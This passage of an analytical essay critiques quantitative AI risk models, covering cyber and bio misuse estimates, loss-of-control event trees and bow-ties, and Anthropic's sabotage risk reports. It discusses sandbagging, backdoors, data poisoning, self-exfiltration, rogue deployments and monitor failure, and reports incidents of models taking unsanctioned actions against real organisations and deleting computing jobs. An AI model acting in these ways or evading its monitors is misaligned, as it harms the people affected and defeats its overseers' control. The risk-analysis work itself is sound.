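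The estimates are very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. A few extreme possibilities pulled the humans' average above at least three-quarters of the outcomes in their own distribution. One human expert apparently overlooked the no-AI baseline and gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of it. The comparisons between scenarios rest mostly on five experts simulated by one AI model, with a single human expert checking for implausible values. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

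The models make testable predictions. Murray and colleagues say one model predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. A rise would be hard to attribute to one level of AI capability, since AI and attackers' habits are changing at the same time. But if AI reached that level and no such rise followed, the researchers would have good reason to revise the model.

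### When one capability helps at every step

Suppose a better AI model raises the success rate of one step in the invented attack from 50% to 60%. Damage rises from $6.25 million to $7.5 million. If the same model raises all four steps to 60%, damage more than doubles, to about $13 million. Multiplying the success rates gives the correct result as long as the analyst changes all four together, and SaferAI's experts do estimate every step for a stated level of capability.

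It is harder to get right when attackers differ. Suppose half the attempts come from groups with a strong AI model, which succeed at each step 80% of the time. The other half come from groups without one, which succeed 20% of the time. Each step would still work half the time for an average group, so an analyst who assumes independence again gets 6.25%. But the groups that succeed at one step tend to succeed at the others:

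(0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) ÷ 2 = 20.6%

That means about 103 successes a year and $20.6 million in damage. Assuming independence gives 31 successes, which understates the risk by more than a factor of three.

SaferAI's method has a partial answer to this. Murray and colleagues ask the experts for the chance that each step works given that the previous one did. Here are the correct answers for the invented attack:

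| Step | Attempts that reach it | Chance of success for those attempts | Attempts that stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 2 | 250 | 68% | 80 |
| 3 | 170 | 76% | 40 |
| 4 | 130 | 79% | 27 |

Multiplying these percentages gives the correct 20.6%. The later steps are no easier than the first, but their success rates are higher because most of the weaker groups have already dropped out. An expert who pictures the same typical group at every step will write 50% four times, and the tree will give the wrong answer even though the expert was asked the right question.

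The error goes the other way when an attacker needs only one of two routes to work. If each route works half the time on average, assuming independence gives a 75% chance that at least one does. With the same strong and weak groups, the chance is 66%, because the weak groups tend to fail at both. The cyber models treat some alternative techniques as independent, so they could overstate the risk at those points. The models also omit the usual allowance for unmodelled routes, which lowers the estimate.

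An expert's estimates for different steps can be correlated too, because someone pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the rest. Suppose one expert gives each of four steps a 40% chance of success and another gives each 60%. Averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying gives a 6.25% chance that all four succeed, while multiplying each expert's estimates first and then averaging gives 7.8%. The second order is better because it preserves the correlation, as the SaferAI simulation does by using one expert's estimates for the whole attack in each run.

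A bigger gap is how the method handles links between the four main factors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people might attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, and that their simulation does not measure this effect. If AI doubled the success rate and this attracted twice as many groups, damage would quadruple. Experts may allow for this when they estimate the number of actors at each capability level, but the method does not require it.

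In an online discussion of their work, SaferAI's researchers defended treating the factors as independent. They agreed that this is a limitation and said they could link the factors using copulas, mathematical functions that describe how uncertain quantities depend on each other. But experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link, and the team was unsure whether the improvement would outweigh the errors from poor estimates. This concern is reasonable, but leaving the links out sets their strength to zero, which is also an estimate and probably a poor one. An easy check would be to rerun the simulation with a few assumed strengths and see whether the conclusions change.

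A critic in the same discussion questioned the whole approach, arguing that experts asked directly about yearly damage could take account of attackers rushing into a profitable crime and victims spending more on defence, which the multiplication leaves out. The researchers replied that narrow questions are easier to answer and reveal where experts disagree, while a single figure wouldn't show which part of an attack AI helps with. They weren't sure that the gain in accuracy on each question remained once the answers were multiplied. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The breakdown is clearly more useful for choosing which defence to improve, but the case for it is weaker when someone only wants the total.

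### An epidemic as the end state

Righetti models attackers who act alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The end state is an epidemic, defined as a transmissible pathogen causing more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The 2009 swine flu would count. This definition is much more precise than "a biological attack", and it excludes deadly attacks with pathogens that don't spread between people, such as the 2001 anthrax letters.

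The model has six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti drew on case studies, interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with other rare events.

The AI estimate is conditional on two test results. A randomised trial would have to show that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Righetti also assumes that nobody adds further safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own figures. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

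| | Baseline | If AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

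The reviewers' agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because they had Righetti's analysis in front of them when they made their estimates.

Most of the increase comes from people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. The model includes about 20 million of them, of whom 1% could make a virus in the baseline and 11% could with AI. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the share of capable graduates who try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million each year. Attempts by this group therefore rise 22-fold, from 0.006 to 0.13 a year, before subtracting those that the authorities stop. The total risk rises about sevenfold, because people with laboratory doctorates account for a large part of the baseline and AI only doubles the share of them who could make a virus.

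The doubling matters because people who find an attack easier also become more likely to try it, a kind of link that SaferAI's simulation leaves out. If Righetti had changed only their ability, attempts by graduates would have risen 11-fold. The factor of two is a judgement, but readers can see it and replace it with their own in the model, which Righetti has put online for that purpose.

The wide ranges overlap, but AI could still make a large difference. In both columns, Righetti assumes a 20% chance that an attack takes off. If the true chance were 40%, both risks would roughly double, and the second would still be about seven times the first. The ratio is therefore less uncertain than either figure.

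Righetti values the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, which would meet the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. If AI could also help people find dangerous new viruses, the expected deaths would rise to about 50,000 a year. None of these figures includes the chance that an AI model passes the tests. They also leave out states, larger groups and non-epidemic weapons, so they cover only part of the biological risk. Even so, Righetti's model includes an estimate of frequency, which a capability threshold does not.

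### A network for judging a threshold

Most companies' cyber thresholds contain no numbers. Among the exceptions that Jackson and colleagues found, the AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. An early OpenAI framework set one at a doubling of attackers' productivity, but OpenAI later dropped that threshold. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds that use probabilities, and suggest using a Bayesian network to estimate whether AI has crossed one.

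Each variable in the network is a node with several possible states; the increase in phishing caused by AI, for example, has four. Arrows show which nodes influence which, and each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the states of the nodes pointing to it. When new evidence arrives, such as a test showing that an AI model writes more convincing messages, a computer updates the probabilities across the network.

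The sample threshold is crossed if AI has changed attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or has caused a "rapid or dramatic shift" in the threats they face. Jackson and colleagues admit that this wording is still vague. The final node could have states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. But the example diagram ends when an employee opens a malicious email, long before any harm, so an analyst would need many more nodes to reach the threshold. The paper gives no probability that AI has crossed it.

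Phishing shows why it helps to include defenders' responses, which the SaferAI models leave out. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected about 97% of phishing messages without any false alarms. At these rates, 1,000 AI-written messages would get 540 clicks if no firm used the filter, about 277 if half of firms did, and about 15 if all did. Ordinary phishing would get 120 without the filter. Whether AI increases or reduces the number of clicks therefore depends on how many firms install the filter, which no test of the attacking AI model can measure. Attackers would also have a strong incentive to look for messages that the filter misses.

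Historical data on phishing are harder to use. An industry group recorded about 275,000 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. Some of that growth came before generative AI was widely available, and criminals had other reasons to send more messages. An analyst who assigned the whole increase to the AI node would greatly overstate AI's effect.

The network's output can also mislead. A 30% probability that the risk is "intolerable" is a degree of belief about the present situation, not a 30% chance of an attack this year. A regulator would still have to decide whether 30% is enough to act on. Jackson and colleagues accept that what is intolerable is for society to decide, and that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into the probabilities the network needs.

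### What trees and networks each leave out of sight

Either an event tree or a Bayesian network can represent the invented attack with strong and weak groups. The Bayesian network would have one node for access to a strong AI model, with arrows to all four steps. If a group succeeds at the first step, the chance that it has the strong model rises from 50% to 80%, so its chance of succeeding at the second step is 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An event tree can include the same 68%, but it doesn't show how that figure was calculated.

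The hidden cause becomes a problem if, for example, the developer keeps the strong model away from all the attackers. An analyst with a network changes one node, and expected successes fall from 103 to 0.8 a year. An analyst with only the tree has to revise all four branches. Lowering only the first branch, from 50% to 20%, would give about 41 successes a year, roughly 50 times too many.

An investigator could also use a network to work backwards from a successful attack and estimate how likely it is that the attackers had help from AI. In the invented example, the probability is more than 99%, since weak groups almost never complete all four steps. But this requires a network with the right links. Murray and colleagues draw their scenarios as Bayesian networks but say they can't use them to answer arbitrary questions of this kind. Each step depends only on the previous one and a benchmark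 score, so the arithmetic is mostly that of an event tree.

A tree shows order and quantity better than the network does. In the earlier table, half of all attempts stop at the first step and 130 reach the last one. A defender can use those figures to estimate how many alerts to expect and decide where to put staff. The network could give the same overall success rate even if nobody had stated how many attempts there are or which step comes first. Jackson and colleagues' example has no initiating event, so readers can easily forget that the number of messages matters as much as the chance that someone opens one.

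A network diagram also doesn't show how many probabilities it requires. A yes-or-no branch in an event tree needs one probability, while a network node with arrows from three others, each with four states, needs 64 sets of probabilities, one for each combination of those states. If data are scarce, experts will have to guess most of them.

SaferAI puts tree-like chains inside a network, which is a sensible compromise if the network includes the shared causes. An analyst can use the network to calculate the branch probabilities and the tree to follow the attempts. For the invented attack, the network would supply the 68% at the second step, and the tree would show the 80 attempts that stop there.

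## Loss-of-control scenarios written as event trees and bow-ties

Criminals attacked companies long before AI could help them, so analysts of misuse can look up how often attacks happened and how often they succeeded. Loss of control has no such record, so researchers have split the question into stages and assigned a probability to each. The answer depends heavily on which stages they choose and how they connect them.

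### Early estimates in stages

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew an early fault tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017). Its top event is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI that has become far more intelligent than people by repeatedly improving itself. The tree traces this event back to the combinations of conditions that could lead to it, which concern both the AI itself and how people develop and manage it. Barrett and Baum built the structure from published literature and offered it as a foundation for later estimates.

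In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six steps in a chain of events up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, act and understand its situation well enough to seek power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
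| Building a version that doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that does but is still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. That increase requires smaller changes to the individual estimates than it might seem. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five and raising the last to 100% gives almost 13%.

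The chain resembles one path through an event tree, but it has no initiating event. Its first step is a fact about technology, and the whole chain can happen only once. It also has no separate place for safeguards, so it doesn't show what better monitoring would achieve. Later, a 2026 bow-tie study added alternative routes and named safeguards, and Anthropic's risk reports considered existing models instead of a hypothetical future AI.

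### A bow-tie with numbers

The bow-tie study, posted in June 2026, has a diagram with the top event in the middle, "loss of human control over advanced AI with autonomous strategic agency". The left side shows six threats that could cause this event, each with two or three barriers that might prevent it. The right side shows six consequences, from collapsing infrastructure to human extinction, with further barriers that might limit them. The range for each input was either taken from surveys, books and reports or inferred. A Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 runs gave a median probability of 12.8% for losing control by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

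They published their inputs in an appendix, so anyone can redo the calculation. Take deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well only until it no longer needs to. The appendix gives this threat a 20% chance of arising. Training the AI to accept correction fails with probability 0.6, monitoring and interpretability (examining a model's internal workings) with probability 0.5, and other alignment techniques with probability 0.45:

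0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027

The other five paths work the same way.

| Threat | Chance that it arises | Chance that its barriers all fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI improves itself very rapidly | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| An AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| An AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
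| An AI subverts its off switches | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People misuse an aligned AI as a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

The unrounded total is 12.4%. The published figure is slightly higher because four of the threats have ranges that stretch further up than down.

Misuse is the least likely threat to arise but makes the second-largest contribution to the total, because it has two barriers and the other threats have three. Adding a third barrier against misuse that failed half the time would cut the total by more than a percentage point. The appendix doesn't explain why misuse has fewer barriers, and an analyst could easily have thought of another.

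### Threats that are not separate events

Most of the six threats would fail the tests for an initiating event. Deceptive alignment is a property of an AI and doesn't happen at a particular time. Subverting an off switch is a safeguard failure, much like a successful jailbreak, so it belongs on a branch of some other threat's path. Values that nobody can correct appear on both sides of the diagram, as a cause of losing control and as a consequence. The path where people deliberately use an aligned AI as a weapon accounts for a fifth of the total, but those people still control the AI, at least at first.

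The researchers add the six contributions together, which is valid only if no two threats can lead to the same loss of control. They state this assumption, but it is hard to accept because an AI that hides its aims, gathers resources and then disables its off switch would fit three rows of the table.

The inputs also don't fit the assumption that the threats are mutually exclusive, because the probabilities of such threats can't add up to more than 100%. The central values add up to 89%, but the upper ends of the ranges add up to 128%. If the values were drawn independently, the total would exceed 100% in about one run in eleven.

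If the six paths were independent instead of exclusive, the chance that at least one led to loss of control would be 11.8%, which is hardly different. Heavy overlap would lower it much more, to 2.7% in the extreme case where every other path succeeded only when the deceptive alignment path did.

### Barriers that fail together

The researchers also assume that the barriers on each path fail independently, which is unlikely. An AI that could fool its monitors would probably also have come through correction training without really changing. If the barriers on each path failed together as often as their separate probabilities allow, the probability of the deceptive alignment path would rise from 2.7% to 9%, because its strongest barrier fails 45% of the time. The combined probability of the six paths would then be 38%.

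So the same appendix supports any figure from 2.7% to 38%, depending on how the threats overlap and how the barriers depend on each other, though neither extreme is likely. The published interval doesn't cover this uncertainty, because every run of the simulation uses the same two assumptions.

Several barriers also appear on more than one path, including alignment techniques and limits on computing power, which each appear on three of the six. Sharing barriers doesn't change the sum of the path probabilities, because each path keeps its own, but it should widen the interval around that sum. If alignment techniques work worse than expected, all three paths that rely on them become more likely at once. The simulation draws a separate value for each path, so a high value on one tends to cancel a low value on another. Drawing one value per run for each shared barrier would make the interval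 about a fifth wider.

Pessimistic experts tend to be pessimistic about every step, and this has a much larger effect. If every input in a run came from the same point in its range, the 90% interval would stretch from about 6% to 23%. In the study's own sensitivity analysis, setting just the six threats to their lowest values gave 8.2%, and setting them to their highest gave 17.9%. Both results are outside the interval that the researchers present as evidence of robustness.

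They also point out that 12.8% agrees with published expert estimates. This is weaker support than it seems, because they used some of those estimates to choose their inputs. For the failure probability of alignment techniques, they cite a survey median of 10% for catastrophe from misaligned AI, which is close to what the model is meant to calculate. Other values have little evidence behind them. The 60% failure rate for containment, for example, draws on informal games in which one person played an AI and tried to persuade another to let it out. They acknowledge this in the appendix, where they often note that no direct quotation supports a figure.

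### A severity score on the wrong scale

According to the abstract, the expected severity is 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, given that people have lost control. The researchers conclude that mitigation is effective in most scenarios. But their formula multiplies each consequence by the probability of losing control in the first place:

Severity score = Σ P(loss of control) × P(barriers fail) × severity

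For human disempowerment or extinction, the three barriers fail together with probability 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.50, or about 0.23, and the severity is 10. This consequence adds 0.128 × 0.23 × 10, or 0.29, to the score. The six consequences add up to 1.80, close to the published 1.85. The score is low mainly because it includes the 87% chance that nobody loses control.

Removing that probability gives the score described in the abstract, which is about 14 on a ten-point scale. The score can exceed the scale's maximum because the formula adds up the severities of consequences that can happen together. The chance of at least one of the six consequences once people have lost control is a more useful figure. Calculated from the appendix's figures, it is 85% if the consequences are independent, and the mildest has a severity of 7. The study's inputs therefore contradict its claim that mitigation usually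 works.

Even the 85% may be too low. The barriers on the right include human overrides, emergency shutdown and an AI's willingness to accept corrections, but an AI that people can override, shut down or correct is arguably still under their control. In the model, a global emergency shutdown still has a 30% chance of working after an AI has just disabled its off switches. The analyst has to estimate that chance given what has already gone wrong, as with restoring the grid after an earthquake.

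### By 2070, not per year

The 12.8% is a probability by a certain date, so it can't be compared directly with a core damage frequency, which is a yearly rate. If the risk were spread evenly over the 44 years from 2026, the rate would be about one loss of control in 320 years. If it all fell in a single decade, the rate would be about one in 73 years during that decade and zero in the others. A regulator deciding what to allow this year would need to know which is closer to the truth.

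The researchers also compare their result with one in a million, a level of risk that some US and Canadian government departments treat as negligible. Agencies generally apply that level to one person's added lifetime risk of cancer from pollution. The comparison adds little, because the chance that everyone loses control of AI by 2070 is a different kind of quantity and would be alarming even if it were far below 12.8%.

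### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's reports concern a narrower question, which is how much risk comes from misaligned behaviour by its own current models. The series began with a pilot by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. By August 2026 the main subjects were Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe:

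1. A model does safety research less well than it could, across many tasks. This is called sandbagging.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It hides backdoors in code to help future misaligned models.
4. It poisons the data used to train future models.
5. It copies itself to outside computers and operates there.
6. It keeps a rogue deployment running inside the company.
7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
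8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Only the fifth and sixth pathways are losses of control in the everyday sense. In most of the others, people could still switch the model off if they knew what it was doing, and the harm comes later. The end state is therefore an increase in the risk of a future catastrophe, rather than the catastrophe itself. In February, Anthropic said it was prioritising versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that likelihood were 2%, an increase of half would take it to 3%. An analyst can't observe such an increase, even afterwards.

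The reports have also changed which behaviour they count. In February, the threat included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. Anthropic left "honest mistakes" out of its April update on Claude Mythos Preview, and the August report leaves them out too. This makes the category cleaner, but it excludes real harms, such as a model corrupting safety research by accident. Thezvi objects that the worst recent failures at OpenAI, which led to a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, caused mostly incidental harm, including damage to the training process.

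### Dividing the harm

Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations in these models, after mitigation. It divides this total in two stages. In words, the first is:

Total = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

The first two terms cover misalignment that emerges naturally in training. The third covers misalignment that a person or another AI introduced on purpose, for example by planting a backdoor.

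The second stage splits the harm through the eight pathways by kind of misalignment. Known misalignment is a kind that Anthropic has reason to believe exists. The rest is unknown, and can be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind:

Harm = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

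Anthropic argues for a rating in words for most of these factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it does | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with expected harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

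This decomposition is more careful than the bow-tie in that its terms don't overlap, so adding them doesn't count anything twice within one report. Thezvi calls it an accounting identity, which is true by definition but may not help estimate the parts.

It isn't an event tree, though. The line between known and unknown misalignment depends on what Anthropic's staff have found out, so a behaviour can move from one row to another without any change in the model. Adding up the risks in successive reports could also count the same harm twice. If a current model poisoned its successor's training data, this report would count the harm under the fourth pathway, and a later report on the successor would count it as deliberately engineered misalignment.

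The last factor in the product is a share of the harm, not of the incidents. Monitors could catch 90% of harmful episodes and still leave most of the harm unmitigated if they miss the most severe ones, just as the classifier stopped nine amateurs but missed the experts. A detection rate measured on ordinary misbehaviour may therefore be a poor guide to this factor.

### One claim behind many

The whole argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. With these capabilities, a model could undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate and restrain it. If the claim holds, finding no sign of a dangerous behaviour is decent evidence that there is none. Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if its models did have these capabilities.

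Nuclear safety analysts would call that a common-cause failure. In an invented example, the first claim has a 90% chance of being true. The table shows how the factors for unknown pervasive misalignment might change if that claim were false.

| | First claim true | First claim false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of pervasive misalignment | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Share of harm left unmitigated | 10% | 80% | 17% |
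| Product | 0.1% | 16% | 1.7% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.5%, less than a third of the correct 1.7%. About 95% of the risk comes from the one case in ten where the first claim is wrong. An analyst who rated each factor separately and always assumed the first claim was true would miss nearly all of the risk.

The same problem affects the case against pervasive misalignment. Anthropic gives four reasons to think it very unlikely:

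- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment.
- When researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, its behaviour was easy to notice.
- The particular training used for the current models probably didn't produce it.
- An assessment of the models' alignment before release would probably have found it.

Suppose the chance of pervasive misalignment was 10% beforehand, and each of these findings is five times as likely from a sound model as from a pervasively misaligned one. Four independent findings would cut the chance to about one in 5,600. But if one hidden weakness could produce all four, they might be little stronger evidence than a single finding, which would cut it only to about one in 46. Covert capabilities would be such a weakness. Another is a model's awareness of being tested, which METR (2026) said might weaken the alignment assessment.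 This was its main disagreement in its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

### Catching a model that tries more than once

The case for mitigation comes closest to an event tree. It covers harmful actions inside Anthropic that staff could still reverse, and it has four steps. A model trying to cause such harm would probably need many attempts. Many of those attempts would be visible to monitors. Monitors would probably catch at least one, and staff would then probably prevent the harm.

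Repeated attempts make detection much more likely if each one gives monitors an independent chance to catch it. If that chance is 15%, the monitors have a 96% chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts. But attempts by the same model are likely to resemble each other, so monitors that miss one may miss the others too. If there were a one-in-five chance that the monitors couldn't recognise this kind of behaviour at all, the chance of catching it could never exceed 80%, however often the model tried.

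Thezvi asks whether Anthropic would really notice, since it learned of the break-ins that occurred during its cybersecurity tests only from a later review. The company's monitoring also doesn't cover all internal use. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how staff discovered some unmonitored agents only because one of them had deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was an honest mistake, but it has no monitoring record to check.

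For irreversible harm, catching one attempt in 20 may be too late. Anthropic argues separately that if a model copied itself outside the developer's systems or set up a lasting rogue deployment, staff would probably notice and limit the damage. Thezvi finds this unconvincing for a model that has already escaped. This argument is the weakest part of the mitigation case, because the developer's main safeguards don't work on a copy running elsewhere.

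### From "very low" to "low"

The overall rating rose in August for the first time.

| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

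The main reason, according to the blog commentary, was the UK AI Security Institute's incident with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later confirmed that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs with it. Anthropic hadn't seen the transcripts when it published the risk report. It acknowledged that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

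That decision was sensible, but it fit the formula poorly. The tests took place in late July, after the report's coverage date, but they were evidence about a model already in scope. Attacking strangers' computers during a security exercise doesn't clearly belong to any of the eight pathways, and it didn't cause a catastrophe, so no term in the sum obviously had to change. The incident did weaken confidence in the reasoning behind all the terms, but the formula has no way to include that loss of confidence.

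Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, on the grounds that planting a capable backdoor would be difficult and few people would want to. The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so, as thezvi points out, it must be at least low. The "very low" rating applies only to the eight pathways.

The argument for leaving out other pathways is largely that staff thought hard about what could go wrong and found these eight. Thezvi replies that handling the eight listed threats is weak evidence that the company can handle unlisted ones, because it prepared for those eight. The eight would be a fair test only if nobody had known about them while designing the safeguards.

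A reader can check that a sum is at least as large as its parts, but little else. Three low factors multiply to one in 1,000 if "low" means one in ten, but to one in a million if it means one in 100. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's claims have plenty of structure, but it is hard to name an observation, short of a disaster, that would show a "low" rating to be wrong.

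The argument for describing risk in words is that numbers would be mostly guesses, and the bow-tie study shows how a table of guesses can produce an interval just three percentage points wide. Anthropic could avoid this false precision by publishing a wide range for each factor. Readers could then see whether a change from "very low" to "low" meant that the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

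### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed reports in this series since the pilot. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The October 2026 review of the misalignment section was lighter, and Jurkovic and colleagues wrote it before Anthropic agreed to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

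Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

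METR and Anthropic therefore agree on the product but disagree about its factors, which matters for the next model. A low rating that depends on limited ability becomes harder to justify with each more capable model, even if nothing else changes, whereas one that depends on good safeguards can still hold if the safeguards keep up. Anthropic's argument about context-dependent misalignment also depends partly on limited ability, since a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe unnoticed.

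Something similar happened with automated research, which Anthropic assesses separately. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report didn't adequately support its rating of "very low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much more access, agreed in November that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which the rating alone doesn't show.

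### Why 12.8% and "low" can both be right

One estimate puts the chance of losing control at about one in eight, while the other rates the risk as low. They measure different things, so both could be correct.

| | Carlsmith's chain | Bow-tie study | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Powerful AI becomes feasible | One of six threats | A misaligned computation |
| System boundary | The whole world | The whole world | The company's covered models, including their use elsewhere |
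| End state | Existential catastrophe | Loss of control, then six consequences | A higher risk of future catastrophe |
| Period | Up to 2070 | Up to 2070 | Models in use on 15 July 2026 |
| Result | A probability | A probability and a severity score | Expected harm, rated in words |

None of the three gives a yearly frequency. The easiest place to start building one is probably Anthropic's fifth pathway, because copying a model out of the company's systems is a definite act. The initiating event would be a model's first unauthorised step towards copying its weights. In an invented example, this happens once in five years. Limits on outgoing data fail to stop it 5% of the time, monitors fail to raise the alarm in time in half of those cases, and the copy manages to keep running elsewhere in a fifth of the rest:

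0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001 a year

Staff could test the data limits and the monitors directly, and outside experts could debate the last figure. The first figure, the yearly rate of attempts, is the hardest to estimate. If the developer finds no attempts in a year of records, using monitors that detect half of all attempts, it can rule out only rates above about six a year with 95% confidence. Using six instead of 0.2 in the tree gives 0.03 escapes a year, or one every 33 years. That rate is 30 times the first answer, and a year of clean records can't rule out either estimate.
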